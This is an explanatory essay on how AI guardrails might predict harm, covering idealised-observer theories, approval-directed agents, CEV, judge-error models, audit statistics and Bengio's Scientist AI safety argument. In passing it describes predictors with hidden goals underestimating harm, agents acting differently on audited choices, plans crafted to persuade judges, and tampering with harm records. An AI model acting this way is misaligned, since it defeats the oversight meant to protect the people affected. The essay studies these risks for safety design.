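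Peter Railton's theory concerns what is good for a particular person. In a 1986 essay collected in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003), Railton points out that people often want things out of ignorance or confusion, so their actual wants are a poor basis for determining what is good for them. Don Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) gives the example of a thirsty person who wants to drink a glass of liquid until they learn it is poison.

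Railton imagines a person, A, turning into A+, who reasons without error and knows everything about A's body, mind and circumstances. Railton holds that what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want in A's own situation. In his example, a traveller feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. His informed self would want him to want clear fluids instead.

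According to *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), Railton asks what an informed person would want for their actual, uninformed self in order to escape a fallacy that arises when the imagined change alters the thing one is asking about. For example, a resident who knew exactly how much lead was in every tap would have no use for a monthly water test, but would want one for their actual, uninformed self. A designer should therefore have informed judges assess a plan on behalf of the people who will live with it.

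Railton's theory could supply the list of interests that Feinberg's account of harm needs. Something would harm a person if it set back what their informed self wants for them. If that is right, informed judgement matches harm, and q(x) can differ from harm only because of missing information, poor reasoning or poor prediction.

But the designer has to idealise the right people in the right way. If a landlord turns away a Roma family, then on Railton's theory what is good for the family depends on what their informed selves would want for them, not on the neighbours' opinion. Firth's observer can judge on anyone's behalf but has to be disinterested. Even with every fact and a week to think, the neighbours are neither the family nor disinterested, so a designer who merely informs them follows neither theory.

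### What an AI system would predict

Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. He described an agent, Arthur, that estimates how highly its overseer, Hugh, would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano accepts this limitation because he expects such an agent's failures to be mild. If Hugh rated actions carelessly, Arthur would do a lazy job, whereas an agent with a badly specified goal might work hard against its owner.

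Hugh could train Arthur to predict his ratings by rating a sample of actions. If Arthur is to predict what Hugh would think after long consideration, Hugh must consider at least some of those ratings for a long time. Christiano suggests predicting what a person would say after a few hours at their desk under normal conditions. Judgments made after a short time are easier to predict, and very long reflection might change someone's priorities in strange ways, for instance by convincing them that they live in a simulation. He hopes to bring in more capable overseers gradually, with existing assistants helping to make each change.

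Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is much more ambitious. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. CEV applies the same idea to all of humanity. It is what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured together.

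The wish to be better people goes beyond correcting factual mistakes. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by the plan if his hatred faded. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of what Fred wants. Yudkowsky also hopes the extrapolation would reveal which of today's accepted practices people will one day regard as they now regard slavery.

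| Proposal | What the system predicts | Possible training data | Missing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm gate using q*(x) | Whether informed judges would call x harmful | Verdicts from residents who have read test results and questioned a chemist | Verdicts based on facts nobody has found |
| Approval-directed agent | How highly an overseer would rate x after long consideration | Ratings that an overseer gave after a few hours' thought | Ratings after years of thought |
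| CEV | What humanity would wish for after learning and maturing together | A readout of people's brain states, or approximate models of their minds | Any example of a finished extrapolation |

Yudkowsky intended CEV as a starting procedure for a superintelligent AI, which might use the result to replace CEV with something people preferred. He called the theory unfinished and said he might scrap it the following year. The harm gate is the least demanding of the three proposals, so informed judgement has the best chance of working there.

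### The water plans with informed judges

A designer can divide the prediction into a question about the water and a question about the residents. Let f be a possible state of the facts, such as "the plan puts lead in the water". If briefing people is enough to inform them, then

P(J* = 1 | x) = Σ P(f | x) × P(J = 1 | x, judges know f)

where the sum runs over the possible states. Chemists can estimate the first factor. For the second, the designer can show residents real or hypothetical test results and ask for their verdicts. The political scientist James Fishkin has collected opinions in a similar way since the 1990s, in "deliberative polls" that question people before and after they study and discuss an issue.

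Suppose the chloramine plan has a 95% chance of putting lead in the water. If 94% of residents would condemn the plan after learning of the lead, and 10% would condemn it after learning there was none, then q*(x) is 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.10, or about 0.90. These figures and the others below are invented.

| Plan | Task score | q(x) | q*(x) | Score − 100q*(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 90 | 0.95 | 0.98 | −8 |
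| Chloramine | 80 | 0.05 | 0.90 | −10 |
| Chlorine | 70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 60 |
| Pump | 40 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 38 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the gate blocks the two harmful plans, and the agent picks the chlorine plan. Any penalty λ between about 23 and 375 gives the same result. With q(x), no setting makes the agent pick the chlorine plan. The briefing corrects both a missed harm and a false alarm, because both errors came from residents judging water by its taste.

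The designer must still decide how much the imagined judges know. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur is deciding whether to drive over a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across.

The same thing can happen with the plan that never tests for lead, which has a 5% chance of contaminated water in its first year. Judges who knew whether lead would appear would condemn the plan only when it did, so q*(x) would be about 0.05 and the gate would permit the plan. Judges who knew only that there was a 5% chance of undetected lead might nearly all condemn it. A gate meant to prevent reckless choices should therefore predict the verdict of people who know the risks but not the outcome.

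### When informed people still disagree

Suppose the waterworks plans to add fluoride, and every resident accepts that the dose will prevent some tooth decay and make nobody ill. After a full briefing, 45% of residents still think that treating people through their water without their consent harms them, and 55% disagree.

Everyone already has the facts, so more information won't settle the matter. As with the homes on the hill, the outcome depends on how the designer counts the answers. With a threshold of 0.2, the gate blocks the plan if q*(x) reflects single answers (0.45) and permits it if q*(x) reflects the majority vote of 101 residents (about 0.16).

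The philosophical theories give no single answer either. On Firth's definition, the plan is wrong only if every ideal observer would disapprove of it. If only some would disapprove, the plan is not wrong, but they would not all approve of it either. On Railton's theory, fluoride can without contradiction be good for one resident and bad for another, but the waterworks has only one supply for both.

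Yudkowsky doesn't want CEV to settle such disputes by majority vote, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might prevail over a weak, confused one of 60%. He also wants the system to act more readily on a "no" than on a "yes", and to call a programmer or shut down if people's extrapolated wishes are too chaotic. Later in the same document, he doubts whether these rules about agreement belong in the starting procedure, because they could make it too hard to improve. For the waterworks, the cautious choice of leaving the fluoride out favors the objectors, and some people will have more tooth decay as a result.

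The same person can also reach different informed judgements. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a certain simulation will end in a blank grid. An education that turned the first person into the second would replace many of his concerns. His judgement of a plan might depend on what he learned first and on how far his education had gone when the designer asked him.

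### Whether a fully informed person is possible

It may be impossible for one person to have full information about every option. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Sobel recalls an objection he made in 1994. To compare all of their possible first kisses, a person would have to know what each would be like. But after experiencing a few, they could no longer experience another as someone who had never kissed anybody.

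Connie Rosati made a related argument in 1995. Fully appreciating a life of sympathetic attention to other people requires being a certain sort of person, and fully appreciating a life of resolute insensitivity to them requires being another. In her view, an adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that no stable personality would be left to prefer one of them. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) replies that she shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He adds that her arguments apply only to theories that require knowing everything about one's options, and not to those that require only what a person is capable of knowing.

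That weaker requirement is enough for the chloramine plan, because a resident can understand a lead test without living several lives. It may not be enough for a plan to flood a valley for a reservoir and move its farmers to the city. Whether the move harms them depends partly on how farming compares with city life, and each way of life shapes the people who would make the comparison. A designer could ask farmers who have already moved, but the move may have changed what they value.

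### Why an informed verdict should count

Even if a fully informed version of someone is possible, the actual person may not care what that version wants. Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what they care about. Someone without empathy may be unmoved by the wishes of an empathetic informed self, much as a person who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie that an imaginary self would love. Beaulieu (1997) replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals are part of what motivates them, so an insensitive person who would like to be kinder already has a reason to listen to their informed self. Sobel notes that people happily ask locals to recommend a restaurant and don't find the advice alien.

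The reply works best when the person would accept the advice once someone explained it. Yudkowsky calls this a short "distance" between what people want now and their extrapolated wishes. At a long distance, people would find the extrapolated wish incomprehensible. He says people helping their friends should stay within a short distance, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's real wishes while Fred protests. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, similarly argues that what an informed self could reasonably want for someone depends on what it could reliably tell them. This suggests that the designer of a harm gate should explain each refusal to the residents and check whether they then agree. If they hear about the lead and still want the chloramine plan, the designer has probably mispredicted their informed judgement.

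In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks the more basic question of why we should inform people before consulting their desires. People put fresh batteries in a watch because it might show the wrong time. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no point in improving the watch. Likewise, he argues, informing people first makes sense if their desires track an independent fact about what is good, but much less sense if their desires determine what is good. According to Sobel, Enoch allows one exception, for philosophers who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value.

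Sobel answers that a desire based on a false picture of an option is not really a desire for that option. Someone looking for their favourite ice cream rinses their mouth between flavours to taste each one properly, without assuming that some flavour is already the correct favourite. In the same way, information about an option helps people want or reject it as it really is.

This is a good answer for the chloramine plan, because residents who approve of it are picturing water without lead. Firth and Yudkowsky also make the judge impartial or kinder, which needs a separate defence because it goes beyond giving the judge an accurate picture of the water. *On the limits of idealized values* concludes that people can choose how much authority to give the verdicts of various imagined selves and processes, but that idealisation is ill-suited to provide one privileged standard. If so, a designer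 who picks a particular idealisation is making a moral choice.

### Does disapproval make an act harmful?

Enoch's watch raises the question Socrates asks in Plato's *Euthyphro*: whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. For a harm gate, the question is whether informed people would condemn the chloramine plan because it is harmful, or whether it is harmful because they would condemn it.

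If disapproval makes an act harmful, harm can seem arbitrary. Putting lead in drinking water would be harmless if informed people approved of it, even though children would lose just as many IQ points. Defenders of this view can reply that the disapproval isn't arbitrary, because informed people disapprove on account of the lost IQ points. But then the lost IQ points seem to explain the harm by themselves, and the disapproval is only evidence of it.

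Railton's theory softens the dilemma, because facts about the traveller's body largely explain what his informed self would want. He is dehydrated, so his informed self would want him to drink clear fluids. Feinberg, by contrast, thinks people have an interest in their health whether or not they care about it. His view seems more natural in the case of lead.

Ideally informed judges could be wrong about harm if their disapproval responds to it, but not if their disapproval is what makes acts harmful. The two views agree about the chloramine plan but can differ over the fluoride plan, where a critic might say that 45% of fully informed residents are mistaken about what harm is. A designer first has to worry that a model's estimate of the verdict is wrong, which can happen under either view.

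### Errors that nobody can correct

Unlike a weather forecast, a prediction of ideal judgement can never be checked against the outcome, because nobody reaches ideal judgement. The designer has to train the model on the verdicts of people who have had some briefing and some time, so it learns to predict the probability that those people would disapprove. Suppose 70% of residents condemn a plan after an hour's briefing, and 90% would condemn it if they had unlimited time. A perfectly trained model returns 0.70. It will score very well on held-out answers, because nothing in the training or test data shows the 0.20 difference.

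Asking a language model what fully informed people would think doesn't avoid the problem, because the model learned mostly from what actual people have written, including many who wrongly believed they were well informed. Strimling's team found that models were highly accurate, but they compared the models with ratings that people had given, so their result doesn't show that models would be as accurate in predicting what fully informed people would say.

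A designer can partly test predictions of what informed people would say. One group of residents could judge plans after an hour and another after a week. The designer could then check whether a model trained on the first group's judgments predicts the second's. This approach fits Christiano's preference for short reflection and small steps. If a second week changed nobody's mind, the designer could be fairly confident that more time would not matter much, though the residents might still share a mistaken standard or lack an undiscovered fact.

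Idealising the judges further may therefore correct more of their errors, but it makes predictions of their verdict harder to check. It is easy to check a prediction of what residents would say after an hour with a chemist, but those residents would still make many errors. Humanity after centuries of moral growth might make far fewer, but no survey could show that a model had predicted its verdict badly. Selecting plans by their predicted verdict makes these undetected prediction errors more dangerous, and a search through enough plans might even find one whose description would persuade the imagined judges to approve it.

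### Which missed harms this reaches

| Missed harm | Would predicting informed judgement catch it? |
|---|---|
| Lead from the chloramine plan | Yes, if someone tests the water or predicts the chemistry |
| A plan that never tests for lead | Yes, if the judges know about the missing tests and the risk |
| Tiny losses to many people | Usually, if the briefing gives the total loss |
| Flattering advice from a chatbot | Perhaps, if users learn how such advice affects people |
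| Sexual harassment before it had a name | Perhaps, if the victims can compare their experiences |
| Rejecting Roma tenants | Not if the judges still discount the families' losses |
| Lead from car exhaust in 1926 | Not without evidence that nobody yet had |

To be informed, users of a flattering chatbot would need to hear about results such as those of Cheng and colleagues, and some might still decide that the advice was right in their own case. An idealisation that gives each judge the facts separately could miss a harm like Carmita Wood's, which the victims understood only by talking to each other. Yudkowsky's condition that people mature together at least allows for such discussion.

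A designer could protect the Roma families by predicting what impartial judges would say, as Firth's theory requires. The designer would then have decided that the families' losses count as much as anyone else's. That is a good decision, but it comes from the designer, not from what the neighbours said.

Leaded petrol shows that informed judgement can be the right thing to predict even when a model lacks the information to predict it correctly. In 1926, a correct prediction would have required information about damage that researchers had not yet measured.

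## Treating people's judgements as evidence about harm

A model trained on judges' verdicts predicts verdicts, however well informed the judges are. A designer can instead have the model predict the harm itself, H, and use verdicts as clues, much as a doctor uses symptoms to diagnose a disease. H is then a latent variable, which means that nobody observes it directly and the model must infer it from its effects. Clues to H include lead readings, blood tests, children's school results and what residents say about their water.

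### How much a verdict tells us

Bayes' rule turns verdicts into a probability of harm. Write J₁, J₂ and J₃ for the verdicts of three individual judges. Then

P(H = 1 | J₁, J₂, J₃) = P(H = 1) × P(J₁, J₂, J₃ | H = 1) / P(J₁, J₂, J₃)

Here P(H = 1) is the prior probability of harm, before anyone has judged the plan, and the denominator is the overall probability of getting those three verdicts.

Suppose 10% of plans do harm, and each judge objects to 60% of harmful plans and 10% of harmless ones. If one judge objects to a plan, the probability of harm rises from 10% to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.09), or 40%. If the judge stays silent, it falls to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.81), or 4.7%. The change depends on how much more likely the verdict is for a harmful plan than for a harmless one.

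Residents who can't taste lead are just as likely to stay silent about leaded water as about clean water, so if chemists put the chance of lead under the chloramine plan at 95%, the residents' silence leaves it at 95%. Under a harm gate built on q(x), the same silence counts in favor of permitting the plan.

To use Bayes' rule this way, the designer needs to know how often each judge errs. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate this from several anaesthetists' assessments of the same patients, with no record of the right answers. For yes-or-no verdicts, their model gives judge j a catch rate, sⱼ = P(Jⱼ = 1 | H = 1), and a false-alarm rate, fⱼ = P(Jⱼ = 1 | H = 0). It assumes that judges err independently of one another on plans with the same H. The probability of a set of verdicts on a harmful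 plan is then a product with one factor per judge, sⱼ for an objection and 1 − sⱼ for silence. For a harmless plan, fⱼ replaces sⱼ.

The calculation begins with a guess about which plans are harmful, such as the majority vote. It uses the guess to estimate each judge's two rates, uses those rates in Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability that each plan is harmful, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. This gives more influence to judges who often agree with other reliable judges and less to those who answer at random.

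Three judges are just enough for this to work. Their answers form eight possible patterns, whose frequencies must add up to 100%, so the data give seven independent numbers. The model has seven unknowns (the overall rate of harm and two rates for each judge), so estimating them leaves nothing in the data to test whether the judges err independently. The designer also has to assume that the judges do better than chance, because otherwise the data would fit equally well with "harmful" and "harmless" swapped.

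### When three judges miss the same harms

Suppose all three judges stay silent about a plan. The prior and their individual rates are the same as before.

| How the judges miss harms | P(all silent \| H = 1) | P(all silent \| H = 0) | P(H = 1 \| all silent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.4³ = 0.064 | 0.9³ = 0.729 | 1.0% |
| All miss the same ones | 0.4 | 0.729 | 5.7% |

If the judges miss the same harms, the risk that a plan is harmful when none of the three judges objects to it is almost six times what a designer who assumed independence would calculate. It is also higher than the 4.7% risk when a single judge doesn't object, because the two extra judges catch no further harms but do raise false alarms. Those false alarms leave fewer harmless plans among the ones no judge objects to, so harmful plans make up a larger share of them.

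Suppose the designer doesn't know any of these rates and fits Dawid and Skene's model to a very large number of verdicts from the judges in the second row. The model reproduces the frequency of every pattern of verdicts exactly. But it estimates that 6.2% of plans do harm, that each judge catches 99% of them, and that a plan none of the three judges objects to has a 1 in 25 million chance of being harmful, when the true chance is about 1 in 17. These judges all notice the same harms, and the method can't distinguish their agreement from accuracy.

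A larger panel doesn't solve this. In a hypothetical town, 10 plans in 100 do harm, but residents can't see the harm from 4 of them, so they react to those 4 exactly as they would to harmless plans. In a second town, only 6 plans in 100 do harm, all of them visibly. The residents' answers follow the same pattern in both towns, whether the designer asks three people or three million. Asking for reasons or degrees of confidence doesn't help either, since residents exposed to lead they can't detect will give the same reasons as residents who aren't exposed to any.

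The judges' answers alone cannot reveal a blind spot that all the judges share. To detect one, the designer needs evidence that depends on the harm but not on the judges' perception of it.

### Measurements, trials and hindsight

For lead, the anchor can be a laboratory test. If the designer tests 100 randomly chosen plans on which the three judges were silent, about six will turn out to be harmful, and the chance of finding none is only 0.3%. A single harmful plan would be enough to discredit the estimate of 1 in 25 million. After enough tests, the designer can estimate how often each kind of plan is harmful when the judges are silent, and use that rate for untested plans.

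Some harms show up only in a comparison. The waterworks could choose districts at random for the new disinfectant and compare children's blood lead levels there with those in the rest of the town. Such a trial estimates how people would have fared without the change, as the comparison test for harm requires, but it measures an average. If a tenth of homes have lead pipes, the average rise across a district will be a tenth of the rise in those homes, and a small trial may miss it. Looking at those homes separately would help, but only if someone had thought of lead pipes as a possible factor.

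An anchor can also miss the same harms as the judges. The federal committee that cleared leaded petrol in 1926 examined people for clear cases of lead poisoning, but not for small losses in IQ. A model anchored to the committee's findings would have learned that the public was right not to worry.

Another option is to ask people again once they know what happened. A user who rates financial advice immediately can judge only whether it sounded sensible, but a year later they know whether they lost money. Because waiting is slow, *RLHS* shows evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate the advice. In three tasks where an AI system acted as a consultant, and in experiments with people, training on these ratings left users significantly better off than training on immediate feedback, and they remained highly satisfied. The benefit also appeared to carry over from one task to another.

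These results are encouraging for advice whose consequences a simulator can predict. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulator query may not capture a multi-stage process, and leaves adaptive simulations to future work. A poor simulator would also lead every judge to miss the same things, however independent their judgements were before.

### Auditing what the agent chooses

Tests cost money, so the designer needs to know how many are enough. If a fraction p of plans do harm, n random checks will find no harm with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n random checks with no harm found, the designer can say with 95% confidence that the rate of harm is below about 3/n. This upper bound is 10% after 30 such checks, 1% after 300 and 0.1% after 3,000. If the test detects only 80% of harms, the bound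 is 3/(0.8n).

The bound applies only to the group from which the auditor draws the sample. Among the thousand water plans, 2.6% of those the gate permitted were harmful, but the agent's favourite was harmful 87% of the time. An auditor who checks 30 permitted plans at random will find no harmful ones about 45% of the time, and will report that less than 10% are harmful. That is true of the permitted plans as a whole, but the town carries out the agent's favourite. If the auditor instead checks two of the agent's favourites, each from a fresh set of plans, there is a 98% chance that at least one will be harmful.

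Auditing choices takes longer than auditing proposals because there are fewer choices. A waterworks that adopts one plan a month would need 25 years to collect 300. Retraining the agent or the predictor changes what gets chosen, so the count has to start again. The agent must also be unable to tell which choices the auditor will check, or it could choose differently in those cases. If a harm would be catastrophic even once, the designer can't wait for it to appear in an audit and has to rely on a prediction made in advance.

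### A cautious bound over competing theories

Predicting harm in advance is difficult when several theories fit the evidence and nobody knows which one is right. In their 2024 analysis of guardrails, Bengio and colleagues use the highest estimate of harm among the theories that are still reasonably plausible. Averaging the estimates from every theory can hide a correct prediction of harm, while taking the highest estimate from any theory could rule out every action on the basis of the least plausible one.

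Invented numbers for the chloramine plan show the difference.

| Theory | Probability given the evidence | P(H = 1) under the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Chloramine leaves old pipes intact | 90% | 1% |
| Chloramine releases lead from old pipes | 9% | 95% |
| Any change of disinfectant poisons the water | 1% | 100% |

The weighted average is 10.5%, so a guardrail with a 20% threshold would permit the plan. One version of the cautious rule multiplies the two numbers in each row and uses the probability of harm from the theory with the highest product. That is the lead theory, so the estimate becomes 95% and the guardrail blocks the plan. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough data, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm, but they don't establish how much data is enough. They assume that each observation is an independent draw from the same source and that the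 true theory has a prior probability above zero.

A more general version allows observations to depend on one another, as they do when an agent learns from its own actions. It ranks the theories by plausibility and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.05, the lead theory stays because 0.09 exceeds 0.05 × 0.99, but the last theory drops out, and the highest remaining estimate is again 95%. With α = 0.1, the lead theory drops out too, and the highest remaining estimate falls to 1%.

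If α is below δ times the true theory's prior probability, the true theory stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, and the highest estimate is then never too low. For example, if the lead theory started with a prior of 1% and the designer wants 95% assurance, α must be below 0.0005. But at that setting the theory that every change is poisonous also stays in the set, so the waterworks can never change its disinfectant. Bengio and colleagues list this kind of excessive caution among the open problems.

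The researchers tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm gave random rewards, and the agent had to learn which arms were best. The machine exploded if a reward exceeded a limit. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 turns. With α near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but collected little reward. With α near one, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, the cautious rule performed much like the simple average, sometimes doing worse on both reward and deaths and sometimes better on both. At high α, the cautious rule usually underestimated the danger of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The experiment supports the theorem but does not show that the cautious rule is better than averaging in practice.

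The experiment leaves out the problem of missed harms, because everyone can see an explosion. Bengio and colleagues discuss a version of that problem in which one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when someone records it. As long as the records are correct, both theories fit the data equally well, and more data will never favour the true one. A small enough α keeps both in the set, which would let a system avoid a first act of tampering with the records. But if the records become incorrect, the theory of actual harm starts to fit the data less well than the theory of recorded harm.

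If the town counts complaints as harm, it wrongly records no harm each time leaded water draws no complaint. A theory that gave harm a 95% chance then loses about 95% of its weight relative to one that predicted no complaint, and three such cases reduce its relative weight about 8,000-fold. A Bayesian system that takes people's verdicts as direct observations of H will therefore become more confident that leaded water is harmless.

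### Keeping "someone claimed x" apart from "x is true"

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system designed to avoid this. It would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. One use would be as a guardrail for AI agents. In *Introducing LawZero*, the post announcing his non-profit for building the system, Bengio compares it to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one. Scientist AI would treat what people say as observations of their behaviour, not as truths.

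In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a method for treating people's judgements as evidence. Before training, software rewrites every source as one of two kinds of record. A factual observation reports a direct measurement, the output of a computation, or a proven statement. A communication act reports only that someone said something, along with who, where and when. Most text is classed as a communication act by default.

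| Statement | How the system treats it | What the system can take as given |
|---|---|---|
| "A resident said on 3 May that the water was safe" | Communication act | The resident said so |
| "A sample taken on 3 May contained 40 parts per billion of lead" | Factual observation | The sample contained that much lead |
| "The water is safe" | Latent variable | Nothing; the system estimates its probability |

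Whenever someone claims x, the system has to consider "x is true" as a possible explanation for the claim. A component called the Explainer proposes this and other explanations, and the Predictor estimates the probability of each. The residents might not report lead because there is none, or because nobody can taste it. If the data include chemistry, readings from other towns and facts about human taste, the second explanation can be more probable even though every resident says the water is fine. Details about each speaker let the system learn whom to trust on which subject, whereas Dawid and Skene's model assumes each judge's error rates are the same for every plan.

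The approach assumes that true facts are good explanations of what people say. If people in different places, speaking different languages, all report rain, actual rain explains their reports more simply than a separate explanation for each person. Bengio and colleagues present this as an assumption for experiments to test. It is weakest when many people share the same mistake. In 1926, for example, "exhaust does no harm" would have been a simple, though false, explanation for the lack of public complaint.

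The separation is also relevant to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that the separation lets people ask what the system believes instead of what a human would say, though the system may still withhold knowledge. The 2026 paper likewise claims only a partial solution, because a model might represent things internally that it can't put into words.

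### Training without a reward for consequences

A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings is rewarded for the effects of its answers, including whether they please the user. The Scientist AI Predictor would instead learn from a fixed dataset, and training would not favour any version of it because of what its answers caused. It could still predict those effects, and if someone later recorded them, the records could be used in a future training run like any other data.

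Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance and define it as a symmetry under any rearrangement of future events that changes neither the past nor any prior probabilities. Training must treat a predictor and its rearranged counterpart the same way, so it can't favour one merely because it leads to a preferred future.

In their example, a marker moves one step left or right along a line, and publishing a forecast of "right" makes a move to the right more likely. Let b(z) be how far the forecast leans to the right when the marker is at position z. A forecaster who wanted the marker to end up at +5 would lean right everywhere below 5, including at 3 and −3. But left and right are mirror images here, so a consequence-invariant predictor must satisfy b(−z) = −b(z). If it leans right at 3, it must lean left at −3, so it can't steer the marker to +5 from every position. The researchers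 acknowledge that it could still steer the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image. They require only the training process to be symmetric, because a half-trained predictor will break the symmetry by accident.

Training does not reward the Predictor when residents are content with a water plan, so it has no incentive to hide the risk in a plan that never tests for lead. A model trained to please the residents would have that incentive.

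### How the guardrail uses H

A separate program decides what to do with the Predictor's estimates. Before releasing an answer, it asks the Predictor how likely a harmful event H is if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. It then calculates

Δ = logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold)

where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)), and treats a negative result as zero. If Δ reaches a threshold α (unrelated to the α in the cautious bound), the program withholds the answer. For an agent, the same test could apply to a proposed action and some safe default.

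The logarithm makes this a test of relative risk. If α is 0.5, the guardrail blocks an answer that raises the probability of harm from 0.01% to 0.02% (Δ = 0.69). It allows one that raises the probability from 1% to 1.5% (Δ = 0.41), although that answer adds 50 times as much risk.

The calculation also assumes that withholding is the safe option. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where withholding is risky too need separate analysis. The 1958 wedding was such a case, because refusing to book it would have harmed the couple.

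Small risks can also add up. Suppose α is 0.1 and the system gives 50 answers, each of which raises the log-odds of the same harm by 0.09. Every answer is below the limit, but if the effects add up, they multiply the odds by about 90 and raise the risk from 1 in 10,000 to nearly 1 in 100. The researchers therefore set a second limit, A_safe, on the total risk from everything the system releases. How to divide that total among individual answers remains an open problem.

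### The 2026 safety argument

A predictor with a hidden goal could defeat the guardrail by underestimating harm whenever that served the goal. The 2026 argument tries to show that training will very rarely produce such a predictor. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, compared with never answering. They sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, and prove that

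P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training can raise the share at most a thousandfold, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

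The inequality follows almost immediately from the definitions, so the argument depends on both numbers being small. Nobody can calculate either one directly. The researchers argue that R_shell is small because serious harm usually takes many errors that fit together. In their example, a chatbot could seriously damage the mental health of 100 users only if the guardrail misjudged about 100 critical replies to each. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

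Bengio and colleagues call this figure illustrative and say that their theorem doesn't assume independence. The example of the three silent judges showed how badly assuming independence can mislead. One misconception, such as the belief that flattery never hurts anyone, could produce all 10,000 errors at once. The probability of those errors would then depend on how common the misconception is, and could be far higher than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

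The researchers argue that C_bad is small because consequence-invariant training never rewards a predictor for causing harm, so only an accidental correlation could push training towards dangerous predictors. They also assume that nobody designed the data or the prior to steer the system towards harm, and that the ideal Bayesian prediction, which training approximates, is good enough to keep the total risk below A_safe. They offer a weaker result that does not rely on the claim about C_bad. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the ideal prediction and becomes as safe as that prediction is.

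The ideal prediction is only the best inference from the available data. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems don't settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. A perfect Scientist AI in 1926 would have honestly reported its uncertainty about exhaust, but it might still have permitted leaded petrol. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) similarly excludes one-off honest mistakes and deliberate misuse from the argument's scope.

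### Who defines H

People decide what H means, and the system infers whether it will happen. Bengio and colleagues call defining H a very difficult normative decision for humans to make. They add that a definition of harm that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They say their argument doesn't need a perfect H because it concerns whether the Predictor develops hidden goals. But a poor definition could still let through actions the guardrail should stop.

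The definition can at least be in ordinary language. The Predictor would consider several readings of a phrase like "harms the residents", and the guardrail could act cautiously if the plan counts as harmful on any plausible reading. This is easiest for harms that depend on facts, such as lead in a child's blood. In the case of the Roma applicants, the system might correctly predict that rejected families will lose a chance at a home, but that loss would trigger the guardrail only if the designer's H covers it.

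Keeping claims apart from facts doesn't settle moral questions either. The Predictor can record that someone said "torture is wrong" and leave open whether it is. If moral questions have true answers, Bengio and colleagues say, the system is not guaranteed to find them, any more than human scientists are. It might therefore explain perfectly why most Americans in 1958 disapproved of interracial marriage and still have no proof that they were mistaken.

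### Criticism and missing experiments

Some critics doubt that the approach would stay safe if it worked. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, an online post, argues that the approach would run into the same alignment failures as AI agents and falls short in both theory and practice. It also objects to the idea of a system that can predict the world but can't model itself. The 2026 design partly answers that objection because its Predictor reasons about the effects of its own answers.

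The worry about agents has become more pressing because Bengio wants to turn the Predictor into one. In an interview recorded in April 2026, he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he would do this by asking the Predictor how likely each action is to achieve a goal while remaining safe. An agent that picks the action the Predictor rates best would search through the Predictor's ordinary mistakes, just as the water agent searched through missed harms. The safety argument doesn't cover this risk because it excludes both such mistakes and agents built on top of the Predictor.

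Wiblin also doubted Bengio's claim that such a system might be more capable than its rivals, because if it were, AI companies would presumably invest in it. Bengio replied that competition keeps the companies focused on small improvements to their current methods. According to Wiblin's summary, other critics fear that the project will arrive too late. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a model on the scale of the leading systems would cost billions.

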